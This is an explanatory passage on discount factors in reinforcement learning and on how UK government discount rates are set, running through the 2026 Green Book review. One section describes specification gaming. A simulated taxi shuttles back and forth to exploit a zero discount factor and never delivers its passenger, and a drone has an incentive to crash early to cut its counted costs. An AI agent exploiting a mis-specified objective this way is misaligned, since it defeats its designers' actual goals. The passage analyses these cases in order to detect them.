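Temporal-difference learning relies on each extra step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by the same γ. Hyperbolic weights have no such common factor. With k = 1, the weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3 between the first and second steps of delay, a ratio of 0.67, but the ratio between the tenth and eleventh steps is 0.92. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) explains that Bellman's principle then fails, because the best plan starting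 today may not contain the best plan starting tomorrow.

Fedus and colleagues get around this by using Sozou's average in reverse. If a hyperbola is an average of exponentials, the value of an action under hyperbolic weights is the same average of its values under exponential weights. Changing the variable from λ to γ = e^(−λ) gives

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γᵗ dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1)

An agent can therefore learn the value of each action at several discount factors γ₁, γ₂, … in the ordinary way, and combine the results:

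hyperbolic value ≈ Σ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) × w(γᵢ) × value at γᵢ

A single neural network produces all the estimates. Most of the network is shared, with a small output layer for each γ, so the extra estimates require little computation. The agent then takes the action with the highest combined value. For a fixed policy, the formula approaches the exact value as the number of discount factors grows. If each estimate is based on the later actions that are best for its own γ, the combined value may not be the value of any single policy.

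The choice of discount factors matters because only those close to 1 give much weight to distant rewards. With k = 1, w(γ) equals 1 for every γ, so the hyperbolic value is the plain average of the exponentially discounted values over all γ from 0 to 1. Averaging over only ten evenly spaced discount factors from 0 to 0.9 gives a weight of 0.45 at one step of delay, compared with 0.5 for the hyperbola. At ten steps the average is 0.049 and the hyperbola is 0.091, and at 100 steps they are 0.0000027 and 0.0099.

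Fedus and colleagues therefore place more of their discount factors near 1, but cap them to keep learning stable. Far beyond the horizon of the largest γ, the approximate weights fall exponentially again.

The first test of the method was a small problem called Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. Each episode has its own hidden hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with k = 0.05, so the agent may die before it reaches the reward. The hyperbolic agent's value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best of several agents, each with a single γ.

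When the agent's k was wrong by a factor of two, its error rose to 0.493 or 0.814, depending on the direction. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's advantage nearly disappeared. Its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

More accurate values did not always lead to better choices. An agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the best path in the original problem, but it would get some other choices wrong. For example, path 8 is better than path 2 under the true hazard, with an expected reward of 1.90 against 1.67, but the agent values path 8 at 1.58 and path 2 at 1.81.

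### The Atari results and later work

Fedus and colleagues then added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a strong agent that combines several improvements to the deep Q-network. The hyperbolic agent did better than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen Atari games, sometimes by a wide margin.

Unlike Rainbow, the agent learned values for many discount factors and used hyperbolic weights to choose its actions. To separate the two effects, the experimenters built another agent that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using a single γ. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning values over several horizons at once, probably because predicting rewards over different distances helps the shared part of the network learn more about the game.

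This result is consistent with their conditions for when hyperbolic discounting helps, because the Atari games have no hidden hazard that changes from episode to episode. The hyperbolic agent also used the same k however long it had survived, so its weights lacked the consistency that comes from updating.

The benefit of learning several horizons also depended on the rest of the agent. Adding them to C51, one of the methods that Rainbow builds on, improved performance in 9 of 10 games. In Rainbow, they worked badly with prioritised replay, which trains more often on past experiences with large prediction errors, and performance fell in 4 of the 10 games. Averaging the errors over all discount factors may have caused this. Using only the error for the largest γ looked better in early results, but those runs were about half finished. Results for individual games are also uncertain because each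 game had only three runs.

The grid-world agent that Samiei and colleagues built also combines several discount factors, but it learns the weights instead of taking them from a formula. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* takes a different approach. It weights step h by γ(h), the chance that the episode lasts that long. When its algorithm looks from step h to the next one, it multiplies later value by

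γ(h + 1)/γ(h)

If the weights are 1/h², this factor is 0.25 at the first step and 0.98 at the hundredth. The agent becomes more patient as the episode continues, as an agent that learns from survival should. The paper proves that the agent's average loss per episode relative to the best policy shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

The agent must keep a separate table of action values for every step up to a cut-off, and the cut-off must grow with the number of episodes. With γ = 0.99, going from 10,000 episodes to a million raises the cut-off from 916 steps to 1,375. The same increase in episodes multiplies the cut-off by about 4.6 with weights of 1/h², and by about 46 with weights of 1/h^1.1.

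### Why the hyperbola has no effective horizon

Those guarantees require weights with a finite sum, which excludes the hyperbola itself. With k = 1, the weights add up to

1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + …

Each bracket is greater than 1/2, and there are infinitely many brackets, so the sum is infinite. The same is true for any other k. An agent that earns 1 per step forever therefore has an infinite return, just as it would without discounting. In terms of survival, the belief behind the hyperbola gives enough probability to tiny hazards to make the expected lifetime infinite.

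A hyperbolic agent therefore has no finite effective horizon. Its weights sum to infinity, so no finite number of steps holds half of the total weight, let alone 99%. The designer has to impose a cut-off, which largely determines the horizon. With k = 1 and a cut-off at one million steps, half of the weight lies within about 750 steps. With a cut-off at a trillion steps, half lies within about 750,000.

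Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks that end. The total weight would be finite anyway, because they use a finite set of discount factors, all below 1. Lattimore and Hutter suggest 1/(1 + kt)ᵝ with an exponent β slightly above 1 (a different β from the present-bias factor). This makes the total weight finite and keeps a similar shape, but the weights still depend on delay, so plans can still reverse.

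### Horizons that grow with age

Attaching power-law weights to the agent's age instead of to the delay avoids both problems. Hutter considers an agent that gives the reward at step t of its life the weight

1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1)

These weights sum to 1/t from step t onward, because each second term cancels the next first term. From step 2t onward they sum to 1/(2t), which is half as much. So an agent at step 100 has half of its remaining weight in the next 100 steps, and at step 10,000 it has half in the next 10,000. The agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, but its plans stay consistent because the weight of each date is fixed.

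The table shows how many steps ahead half of the remaining weight lies, for an agent of two different ages.

| Weight of the reward at step t | At step 100 | At step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γᵗ, with γ = 0.99 | 69 | 69 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 14 | 139 |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/t^1.5 | about 300 | about 30,000 |
| 1/(t ln² t) | about 9,900 | about 100 million |

The second row comes from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The horizon formula printed there omits a factor of 2, which the table restores. The horizon grows roughly with the square root of age in that row and with the square of age in the last row.

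Hutter likes a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age because the designer does not have to fix a time scale in advance. He suggests that people do something similar, since they rarely plan further ahead than they have already lived. But the designer still chooses when the agent starts counting steps. At step 1, an agent with weights of 1/(t(t + 1)) puts half of its weight on the immediate reward, so it may ignore the late costs of its first decisions. Resetting the count to 1 would make an experienced agent equally short-sighted. The best action can also depend on the agent's age, not only its state, so the agent needs a more complicated policy than one with a constant γ.

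## Discount factors that depend on the situation

Hyperbolic weights depend only on the length of a delay, not on what the agent does in the meantime. That does not suit a drone that can fly through a storm or around it, because its risk depends on its route. An alternative is to replace the constant γ with a function γ(s, a, s′), which gives a separate discount factor for each combination of current state s, action a and next state s′. A reward's weight is then the product of the factors along the path to it:

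weight of the reward k steps ahead = γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γₖ

Suppose the drone survives each step in calm air with probability 0.999 and each step in the storm with probability 0.9. The direct route takes 20 steps, five of them in the storm, so a reward at the end has a weight of 0.999¹⁵ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.58. A 50-step detour through calm air gives the same reward a weight of 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. With a constant γ below 1, the shorter route would always give the reward more weight.

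The horizon now also differs from path to path. A drone that stays in calm air has an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, compared with 10 for one that stays in the storm.

Bouvrie and Maggioni (2012), in *Multiscale Markov Decision Problems*, compare the product to the present value of payments when interest rates change from year to year. A payment due in three years is divided by 1 + r for each of the three years, with a different r each time. They note that other ways of combining the factors are possible, but that the product is the usual choice because it keeps a Bellman equation:

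V(s) = average of [R₀ + γ(s, a, s′)V(s′)]

The product also keeps plans consistent, because all the rewards still ahead of the agent share the factors already behind it.

### Ending an episode with a factor of zero

A discount factor of zero removes all later rewards from the return, just as the end of an episode does. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) uses this to describe tasks that end and tasks that never end in the same way. The environment's rules stay the same, and only the discount function changes.

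Her simplest example has three states in a row. The agent starts in state 1 and gets a reward of -1 per step. It finishes by moving right from state 3, which returns it to state 1 to start again. The discount factor is 0 for that move and 1 for all others. The usual alternative is to add an artificial final state where the agent stays forever with no reward.

The discount factor of 0 has to be assigned to the move, not to the state it leads to. If every arrival in state 1 had a factor of 0, the agent would calculate a total penalty of 1 for moving left from state 2 to state 1, and 2 for moving right twice to finish. It would therefore move left, away from the finish.

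White also considers factors slightly above zero, which she calls soft termination. In a simulated city, a taxi receives a reward of −1 per step and a small penalty for each turn, and the turn penalty doubles with a passenger on board. When the factor at the pickup was 0, the agent minimised its turns on the way to the passenger and ignored which way it would face afterwards. In the trip she illustrates, its total reward was −8. With a factor of 0.1, it approached from a better direction and its total reward was −7.7.

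In theory, a constant γ should also have found the better route. White attributes its failure to numerical imprecision, so the result is evidence that situation-dependent discounting has a practical advantage in one small task, not that constant discounting is flawed.

### Actions that take different lengths of time

Agents often choose between actions that take different amounts of time, such as inspecting a bridge for a day or rebuilding it for a month. If each step has the same discount factor γ, an action that takes d steps multiplies the weight of all later rewards by γᵈ. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 0.99 for the inspection and 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 for the rebuilding.

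Applying a discount factor of 0.99 to every decision, regardless of duration, overvalues long actions. Suppose an agent can indefinitely repeat either a one-day job that pays 1 at the end or a 30-day job that pays 20 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the short job is worth 99 and the long job about 57. If the designer applies 0.99 once per job instead, the long job's value becomes 1,980, and the agent chooses it even though it earns less per day.

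If an action's duration d is random, the correct discount factor is the average of γᵈ, which is larger than γ raised to the average duration. With γ = 0.99, an action that is equally likely to take 1 or 100 steps has a factor of (0.99 + 0.366)/2 ≈ 0.68. Using the average duration of 50.5 steps would give 0.60. Any rewards during the action also need to be discounted according to the step on which they arrive.

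Discount factors that depend on the situation matter when a planner simplifies a large problem. Bouvrie and Maggioni divide an environment into regions joined by a few bottleneck states, such as the doorways between rooms, and then plan with actions that each cross a whole region. One crossing may replace 5 small steps and another 50, so applying the same discount factor to every crossing would distort comparisons between them.

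An option is a policy for a subtask, together with a rule for when to stop. White shows that a designer can express the stopping rule as a discount factor equal to 1 minus the probability of stopping in the next state. If an option stops with probability 0.2 on entering a certain state, its discount factor there is 0.8.

### Pitis's argument from rational preference

So far, the reasons for varying γ have been practical. Pitis (2019) argues in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that a rational agent's preferences need not fit a constant γ.

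Pitis gives the example of a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, low, middle and high. The walker never stops walking and can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility to each of several plans. The last column shows the values that result when γ is 0.9 and the rewards are chosen to match the first five rows.

| Plan | Assigned utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
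|---|---|---|
| Low forever | 100 | 100 |
| From middle, jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| From middle, wait one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| From high, jump to middle and then low | 70 | 70 |
| From high, wait one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| Middle forever | 0 | −20 |
| High forever | 50 | −30 |

Waiting one step on the middle path lowers a plan's value from 80 to 70. With γ = 0.9, the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying on the path forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Likewise, the high path has a reward of −3 per step and a value of −30. These values reverse the order assigned to the two plans of staying on a path forever. Any other constant γ below 1 gives the same reversed order, because the middle path's reward always exceeds the high path's by 10(1−γ).

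Giving each path its own discount factor solves the problem. With a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 on the high path, staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and waiting one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required. A reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 fit the middle path.

Pitis derives this freedom from seven axioms about preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility: the agent never prefers prospect A to prospect B and also B to A, its preferences satisfy a form of transitivity, mixing two options with the same third lottery does not change which is better, and no prospect is infinitely better or worse than another. Together they imply that the agent's preferences can be represented by a utility function U, which is unique except for its zero point and scale.

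Under the fifth axiom, actions the agent would never have occasion to take don't affect its preferences. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank later policies the same way before and after it takes an action. The seventh, horizon continuity, requires that, as n grows, the value of following policy A for n steps and then switching to policy B approaches the value of following A forever.

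The sixth axiom does most of the work. Fix a state s and an action a. The utilities of later policies as judged before the action, and their average utilities as judged after it, must represent the same preferences. Two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only in zero point and scale, so

U(s, a, then policy A) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × average U(s′, policy A)

The shift in zero point is the reward, and the change of scale is the discount factor. This step allows the discount factor to vary with the state and action, and to be 1 or greater.

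The argument is valid, but some of its premises are open to doubt, such as Pitis's assumption that preferences do not depend on the past. Someone whose enjoyment of a meal depends on what they ate yesterday violates this assumption unless the state includes yesterday's meal. Pitis shows how to build a state that contains whatever history matters, though that state may need infinitely many values. A designer who accepts such large states can also keep γ constant by storing the accumulated discount in the state and scaling the rewards to match. The cliff example therefore rules out a constant γ only if the model has just three states.

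The agent also never chooses between prospects that start in different states. For example, a walker on the high path cannot choose to be on the low one. Pitis imagines a choice made before the agent knows where it will start, and adds that a designer faces a similar choice when setting up the agent. He admits that such preferences are hard to measure in practice.

The horizon continuity axiom assumes a form of impatience instead of deriving it. An agent that maximises average reward violates the axiom, because if it switches to policy B, its long-run average reward is that of B, however late it switches. Anyone who thinks average reward is a reasonable goal has grounds to reject the axiom.

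Pitis proves that the axioms also permit a constant γ. He shows that for any constant γ below 1, suitable rewards reproduce both the best policy and its values. A varying factor therefore matters only for ranking policies other than the best one.

Using a constant discount factor can still affect behaviour when an agent cannot find or represent the best policy. Suppose the walker on the high path can either stay there forever or drop to the middle path and stay there. Under Pitis's utilities, staying high is worth 50 and dropping is worth −2. With a constant γ of 0.9, staying high is worth −30 and dropping is worth −20, so the walker drops.

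### Factors above 1

A factor above 1 increases the weight of everything that follows. In finance, this happens when the interest rate r is negative, which makes the factor 1/(1 + r) greater than 1. Such a factor cannot be a chance of survival, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, cite historical evidence that the discount rate is negative about a third of the time. They also describe pricing models that give a payoff more weight if it arrives when consumption is growing slowly. A related idea is to use lower discount rates for projects that pay off in disasters.

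Earlier work by Meyer and by Epstein concluded that the factor could never exceed 1. If an agent could repeat an action with a factor of 1.2 forever, the weights would grow without limit. Pitis replies that the environment may make endless repetition impossible. In his example, a walker who tries to stay on the high path earns 25 per step with a factor of 1.2, but has a 50% chance at each step of slipping to the middle path, where the best plan is worth 80. The value U of trying to stay high satisfies

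U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5

The walker who never slips would have an infinite return, but the probability of that is zero.

Sargent and Stachurski give the general condition for values to stay finite. For a given policy, they use a matrix with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Each entry is the probability of that transition multiplied by its discount factor. The spectral radius, ρ, is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Over many steps, the expected discount weight changes by a factor of about ρ per step, so all values are finite if ρ is below 1. When γ is constant, ρ equals γ.

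Consider a normal state with a factor of 0.9 and an exceptional state with a factor of 1.1. At each step, the process moves from normal to exceptional with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.5. The matrix is

| From | To normal | To exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Exceptional | 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 |

For a two-by-two matrix of this kind, ρ is half of the diagonal sum plus half of the square root of (the diagonal difference squared plus four times the product of the other two entries):

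ρ = ½ × [1.27 + √(0.17² + 4 × 0.18 × 0.55)] ≈ 0.961

A reward of 1 per step is therefore worth a finite amount, about 23.3 from the normal state and 30.7 from the exceptional one.

Now suppose both states last five times as long, with transition probabilities of 0.04 and 0.1. The process still spends two sevenths of its time in the exceptional state, so the average factor is still 0.957. But ρ rises to about 1.016, and the value of a steady reward becomes infinite, because long runs in the exceptional state are now common enough for their growing weights to dominate the expected value. An average factor below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a finite value. Sargent and Stachurski likewise find that ρ tends to rise when the factors vary more and when high values persist.

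When the agent chooses its actions, the condition requires ρ to be below 1 for every available policy. The condition fails if the agent can stay in the exceptional state forever. If it holds, a best policy exists and repeated Bellman sweeps converge to its values, although a single sweep can temporarily increase the error. In a published economic model whose discount factor ranges from 0.95 to 1.04, ρ is 0.9996, so the condition holds. A constant γ of 0.9996 would give a horizon of 2,500 steps.

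### The incentive to enter a heavily discounted state

In these economic examples, the discount factor changes for reasons outside the agent's control. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) makes such assumptions explicit by treating the discount factor as a variable in a causal model, with its own equation. In the paper's example, a consumer's patience switches at random between two values. The consumer sees the current value before deciding how much to spend, but spending does not affect the next value, so a diagram of the model has no arrow from the decision to the discount factor.

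If an agent's actions can affect its discount factor, the agent can raise its return by changing how much the future counts. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 at every step forever. In a state with γ = 0.99, its return is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. In a state with γ = 0.9, it is −10. An agent that can enter the second state instead of the first raises its return by 90, although its reward at each step is still −1.

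The agent would even accept an extra one-time penalty to get there. If the move takes one step at γ = 0.99, entering is worth −1 − 0.99 × 10 = −10.9 before the extra penalty. Staying is worth −100, so the agent accepts any extra penalty below 89.1. With an extra penalty of 80, its penalties total 1,080 after 1,000 steps, compared with 1,000 if it had stayed.

White's taxi did something similar in another version of the task. The designer had set the discount factor to 0 whenever the taxi was at the pickup point with the passenger on board, instead of only for the pickup itself. After collecting the passenger, the taxi drove one square away and came back, because each return appeared to cancel all later penalties. Going back had a value of −2.6, which was higher than the value of driving to the destination, so the taxi kept going back and forth and never delivered the passenger.

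A single low discount factor can make a large loss count for little. A loss of 1,000 in 20 steps has a discounted value of about −818 at γ = 0.99. If one of the 20 transitions instead has a factor of 0.1, like the soft termination in the taxi task, the value is only about −83. An agent would accept a detour with a penalty of several hundred to pass through that transition, even if the loss still arrived in full.

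Whether this is a mistake depends on what the low factor represents. If γ = 0.9 means that the process, along with its costs, has a 10% chance of ending at each step, the agent is right. A company that pays 1 a month for a lease should welcome a change that makes the lease expected to last 10 months instead of 100. If the designer lowered γ to stabilise learning or to separate one subtask from the next, the costs continue, and the gain of 90 comes from a specification error.

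Even a correct survival chance can give a bad result if the rewards are incomplete. Suppose the drone costs 1 per step to run, and its chance of surviving each step is 0.99 in calm air and 0.9 in the storm. Flying into the storm cuts its expected running costs from 100 to 10, so the agent has an incentive to crash early. A penalty for crashing does not remove this incentive if survival is the only reason for discounting, because the drone will eventually crash in either place and the penalty lowers both values by the same amount. Including the benefit of keeping the drone in service can remove it. If that benefit is worth 3 per step, the net reward is 2 per step, and staying in calm air is worth 200, compared with 20 in the storm.

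When γ varies, adding the same amount to every reward can therefore change which behavior is best, although it is harmless in an endless task with a constant γ. In this example, adding 3 to every reward makes an agent that sought the storm avoid it. A designer who shifts the rewards to make training easier can change the agent's goal by accident.

The designer can detect the error by simulating the trained policy, ending each run only when the real process would end, and adding up the actual costs. In the lease example, the total falls when the agent enters the low-γ state. In the taxi example, the total keeps growing for as long as the simulation runs.

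## How governments choose a discount rate

A government that considers a flood barrier has to compare a cost it pays now with benefits that arrive over many decades. Many governments do this with a social discount rate, a yearly rate r that converts each later benefit into a present value, its worth today. A benefit of B in t years has the present value

PV = B/(1 + r)ᵗ

An agent with yearly steps and γ = 1/(1 + r) gives this weight to a reward t steps ahead. The amounts are in real terms, meaning analysts remove inflation before they discount.

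The rate can determine whether a project goes ahead. If the barrier prevents 100 million in damage 50 years from now, it is worth up to 37 million today at a rate of 2%, but only 3.4 million at 7%.

### Time preference or opportunity cost

Economists disagree about what r should measure. Under the social opportunity cost approach, it is the return the money would have earned if invested privately. If private investment returns 7% a year, 100 grows to 761 in 30 years, while a public project that returns 3% turns it into 243. A government that chooses the public project leaves the country poorer, and it could have used the larger sum to help the people the project was meant for.

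This approach also pushes public bodies to earn returns comparable to those of private firms. The UK's discount rates from the early 1970s arose from a concern that nationalised industries were earning less than private firms, according to *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the UK Treasury.

The social time preference approach is instead based on how much society values consumption next year relative to consumption now. Its supporters argue that a government should maximise welfare, and that private returns also reflect, for example, compensation for risk and the taxes investors expect to pay. Much of the money for public projects also comes out of consumption, so it displaces less private investment than assumed in the example. The 761 only helps people in 30 years if somebody keeps reinvesting the returns until then.

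In an economy without taxes, risk or other frictions, the two rates would be equal, because people would save more whenever investment paid more than they required for waiting. In a real economy, one way to combine the rates is to discount at the time preference rate but multiply the cost of displaced private investment by a factor greater than one, which economists call the shadow price of capital.

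The UK bases its discount rate on time preference. Most respondents to a survey by Freeman and Groom wanted to keep this approach. CETEx, a research centre, also supported keeping it in its submission, *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*.

### The Ramsey rule

Governments often quantify social time preference with a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the British mathematician Frank Ramsey. The formula accounts for two reasons to value a pound next year less than a pound now. Society may give later welfare less weight merely because it is later, which is called pure time preference and written δ. People may also be richer next year, in which case an extra pound adds less to their welfare.

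The effect of wealth depends on μ, the elasticity of marginal utility. If a person's consumption is c, an extra pound adds welfare in proportion to c^(−μ). With μ = 1, someone who consumes twice as much gains half as much from an extra pound, and with μ = 2, they gain a quarter as much.

Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate g. Next year it is c(1 + g), so an extra pound then adds (1 + g)^(−μ) times as much welfare as it does now. Pure time preference divides this by 1 + δ, so

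1/(1 + r) = 1/[(1 + δ)(1 + g)^μ]

When the rates are small, the product is close to a sum, which gives the Ramsey rule:

r ≈ δ + μg

A government with δ = 0 cares equally about welfare at every date. If μ = 1 and g = 2%, it still discounts money at 2% a year, because it expects future recipients to be richer. If it expected consumption to shrink by 1% a year, its rate would be −1%, and a pound next year would count for more than a pound today.

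### How the UK arrived at 3.5%

The Green Book is the UK government's manual for comparing the costs and benefits of public projects. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance published alongside it in February, adds a further term to the Ramsey rule, L, for catastrophic risk:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

The evidence supports a range of values for each parameter. The Treasury cites a plausible range of 0% to 1% for δ, and estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for μ, both higher than the value it uses. For g, it cites average consumption growth of 2.2% a year from 1949 to 2016, but 1.7% from 1996 to 2016.

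L covers unpredictable events that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters, plus a small premium because most projects have larger benefits when the economy does well. If all of L were a hazard rate, the process would have about a 63% chance of ending within a century. That seems far too high for an event that wipes out the benefits of every public project in the country, so L makes more sense as a mixture of risks.

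The 3.5% rate applies to the first 30 years, then falls to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. These are forward rates, so each applies only to the years in its own band. To value a benefit 60 years away, an analyst divides by 1.035 thirty times and then by 1.03 thirty times, which leaves a weight of 0.147. Health effects have a separate, lower rate.

For projects that last more than 50 years, the February guidance also requires a second calculation without δ. Leaving out δ raises the weight of a benefit in year 100 from 0.051 to 0.077. The Treasury justifies this by citing the Stern Review's conclusion that pure time preference is not ethically defensible where a decision irreversibly transfers a lot of wealth from the future to the present.

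### What Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about

The Stern Review was a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the UK government. It recommended large and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who had built one of the main models of climate and the economy, thought that cuts should start modestly and grow. Much of the difference came from the discount rate, and both men could write theirs with the Ramsey rule:

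| | Time preference term | μ | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% |

At these rates, climate damage of one trillion dollars in 100 years has a present value of 249 billion dollars for Stern and less than 5 billion for Nordhaus. A policy that prevents this damage for 50 billion dollars today is well worth its cost at Stern's rate but not nearly worth it at Nordhaus's, even if both economists agree on the damage.

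The time preference term, δ, explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern and Nordhaus, although people often describe their dispute as one about δ. The rest comes from μg, which is 1.3% for Stern and 4% for Nordhaus. If Nordhaus had used Stern's 0.1% and kept his other values, his rate would still have been 4.1%. Stern thought δ should be zero and added 0.1% for the chance that humanity does not survive, so strictly his figure belongs with L rather than with pure time preference.

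Stern treated the choice of parameters as largely ethical and asked how a government ought to weigh people at different dates. Nordhaus wanted parameters that together reproduce the returns people actually earn on capital. He objected that Stern's rate of 1.4% is far below those returns, so a society that discounted at that rate would save much more than real societies do. Stern's defenders reply that how much people save for themselves is poor evidence of what they owe to people not yet born.

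Market returns alone cannot determine the parameters, because different combinations give the same rate. With g = 2%, Stern's 0.1% and a μ of 2.7 also give 5.5%. A high μ expresses strong concern for the poor, so it favours the present when future people are expected to be richer, but would favour the future if climate change made them poorer. The expected growth of consumption therefore matters as much as the two ethical parameters.

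### Why an uncertain rate declines

Martin Weitzman, an American economist, argued in 1998 that governments should respond to uncertainty about the right rate by lowering it for distant years. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and stays the same forever. The present value of a future benefit is then the average of its values at the two rates, and one can work out which single rate would give that average:

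| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 0.742 | 0.131 | 0.437 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.137 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.4% |

The equivalent rate starts near the simple average of 4% and falls towards 1% as the delay grows. At long delays, the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average weight, as the riskier machines did in the earlier example of an uncertain hazard.

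In a later paper, Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for their preferred rate. Their answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3%. He fitted a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, the gamma distribution, which gives the forward rate

r(t) = m/(1 + ts²/m)

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. With these figures, the rate falls from 4% now to 1.2% after 100 years. If s equalled m, this would be the k/(1 + kt) of hyperbolic discounting.

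The economist Christian Gollier pointed out a well-known difficulty with the argument. If we average future values instead of present values, the same uncertainty seems to imply a rate that rises with time. For example, £1 invested for 100 years grows to £2.70 at 1% and £868 at 7%. The average is £435, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. Both averages leave out how well off people are in each case, and therefore how much an extra pound is worth to them. After correcting for this, they found that the two methods agree and that the rate declines with time.

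As with an unknown hazard, the discount rate declines only if uncertainty about growth persists from year to year. Freeman and Groom found that UK consumption growth from 1830 to 2025 varied too little, and its fluctuations faded too quickly, to justify much of a decline. The rate declines strongly only if the economy might enter a different regime, such as a long period of slow growth. Many of the people they surveyed do expect growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

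Declining rates can make a government reverse its plans, because the UK bands depend on the delay from the appraisal date, not on the calendar year. Suppose a project costs 100 in year 31 and pays 103.25 in year 32. Under the February guidance, an appraisal today uses a 3% rate between those years, so the payment is worth 100.24 in year 31 and the project passes. If the government appraises the project again in year 31, the payment is only one year away and the rate is 3.5%, so the payment is worth 99.76 and the project fails.

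A reversal like this is an error if only the date has changed, but it may be reasonable if the government has learned something in the meantime, as when an agent lowers its estimate of a hazard after surviving it. Thirty years of fast growth, for example, would be a reason to expect a higher g than before. The bands don't adjust to new evidence, so the Treasury has to re-estimate the rates from time to time.

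### The 2026 review

According to HM Treasury, promoters of long-term projects complained during 2025 that the discount rate unfairly counted against their projects. The Treasury then commissioned the review by Freeman and Groom, who reported on 30 June 2026 and recommended a rate of 3% for standard projects. They also proposed 1.5% for projects that protect society in a disaster, such as preparations for a pandemic, a war or a large terrorist attack.

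| | February 2026 guidance | Review, standard projects | Review, disaster protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for years 1–30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Rate for years 31–75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Rate for years 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Weight of a benefit in 30 years | 0.356 | 0.412 | 0.640 |
| Weight of a benefit in 100 years | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.339 |

The 3% has two parts, 2% for a benefit without risk and 1% for the risk of a typical public project. For the risk-free part, Freeman and Groom updated the Ramsey rule and added a term for rare economic disasters:

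r = 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They lowered g to 1.5% because the old 2% was the average from 1949 to 1999 and growth has since slowed. They raised μ to 1.25 because recent estimates lie between 1 and 1.5. These changes nearly cancel, since μg falls only from 2% to 1.875%. The disaster term accounts for most of the fall in the discount rate. A small chance of a severe slump makes a safe benefit more valuable, because the benefit would still arrive when people are poor and need it most. A lower discount rate reflects that extra value.

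Freeman and Groom treated the 1.875% as an approximation. Their own parameter ranges would allow a risk-free rate anywhere from 0% to about 3.1%, so they checked the figure against other evidence, including the yields on inflation-protected UK government bonds. In June 2026, these yields ranged from 1.7% on ten-year bonds to 2.2% on 20- and 30-year bonds. Both approaches gave about 2%, so the long-standing dispute between time preference and opportunity cost made almost no difference to the risk-free rate.

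The choice of approach made more difference to the premium for risk. Freeman and Groom put this at about 0.5% on the time preference approach and 1.9% on the opportunity cost approach. They derived the higher figure from the extra return of about 5% a year that investors require to hold UK shares, and an estimate that public projects are less than half as sensitive to the state of the economy as shares are. They settled on 1%, which also matched their survey. L therefore stays at 1%, but it now represents a premium for risk rather than a vague allowance for catastrophe.

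For disaster protection, the premium is −0.5%, which gives a discount rate of 2% − 0.5% = 1.5%. To see why the premium can be negative, suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster that halves consumption. One project pays 20 in the disaster and nothing otherwise. Another pays 1 whatever happens. Both have an expected payment of 1. With μ = 1.25, an extra pound adds about 2.4 times as much welfare in the disaster, so the first project adds 2.4 units of expected welfare and the second only 1.07.

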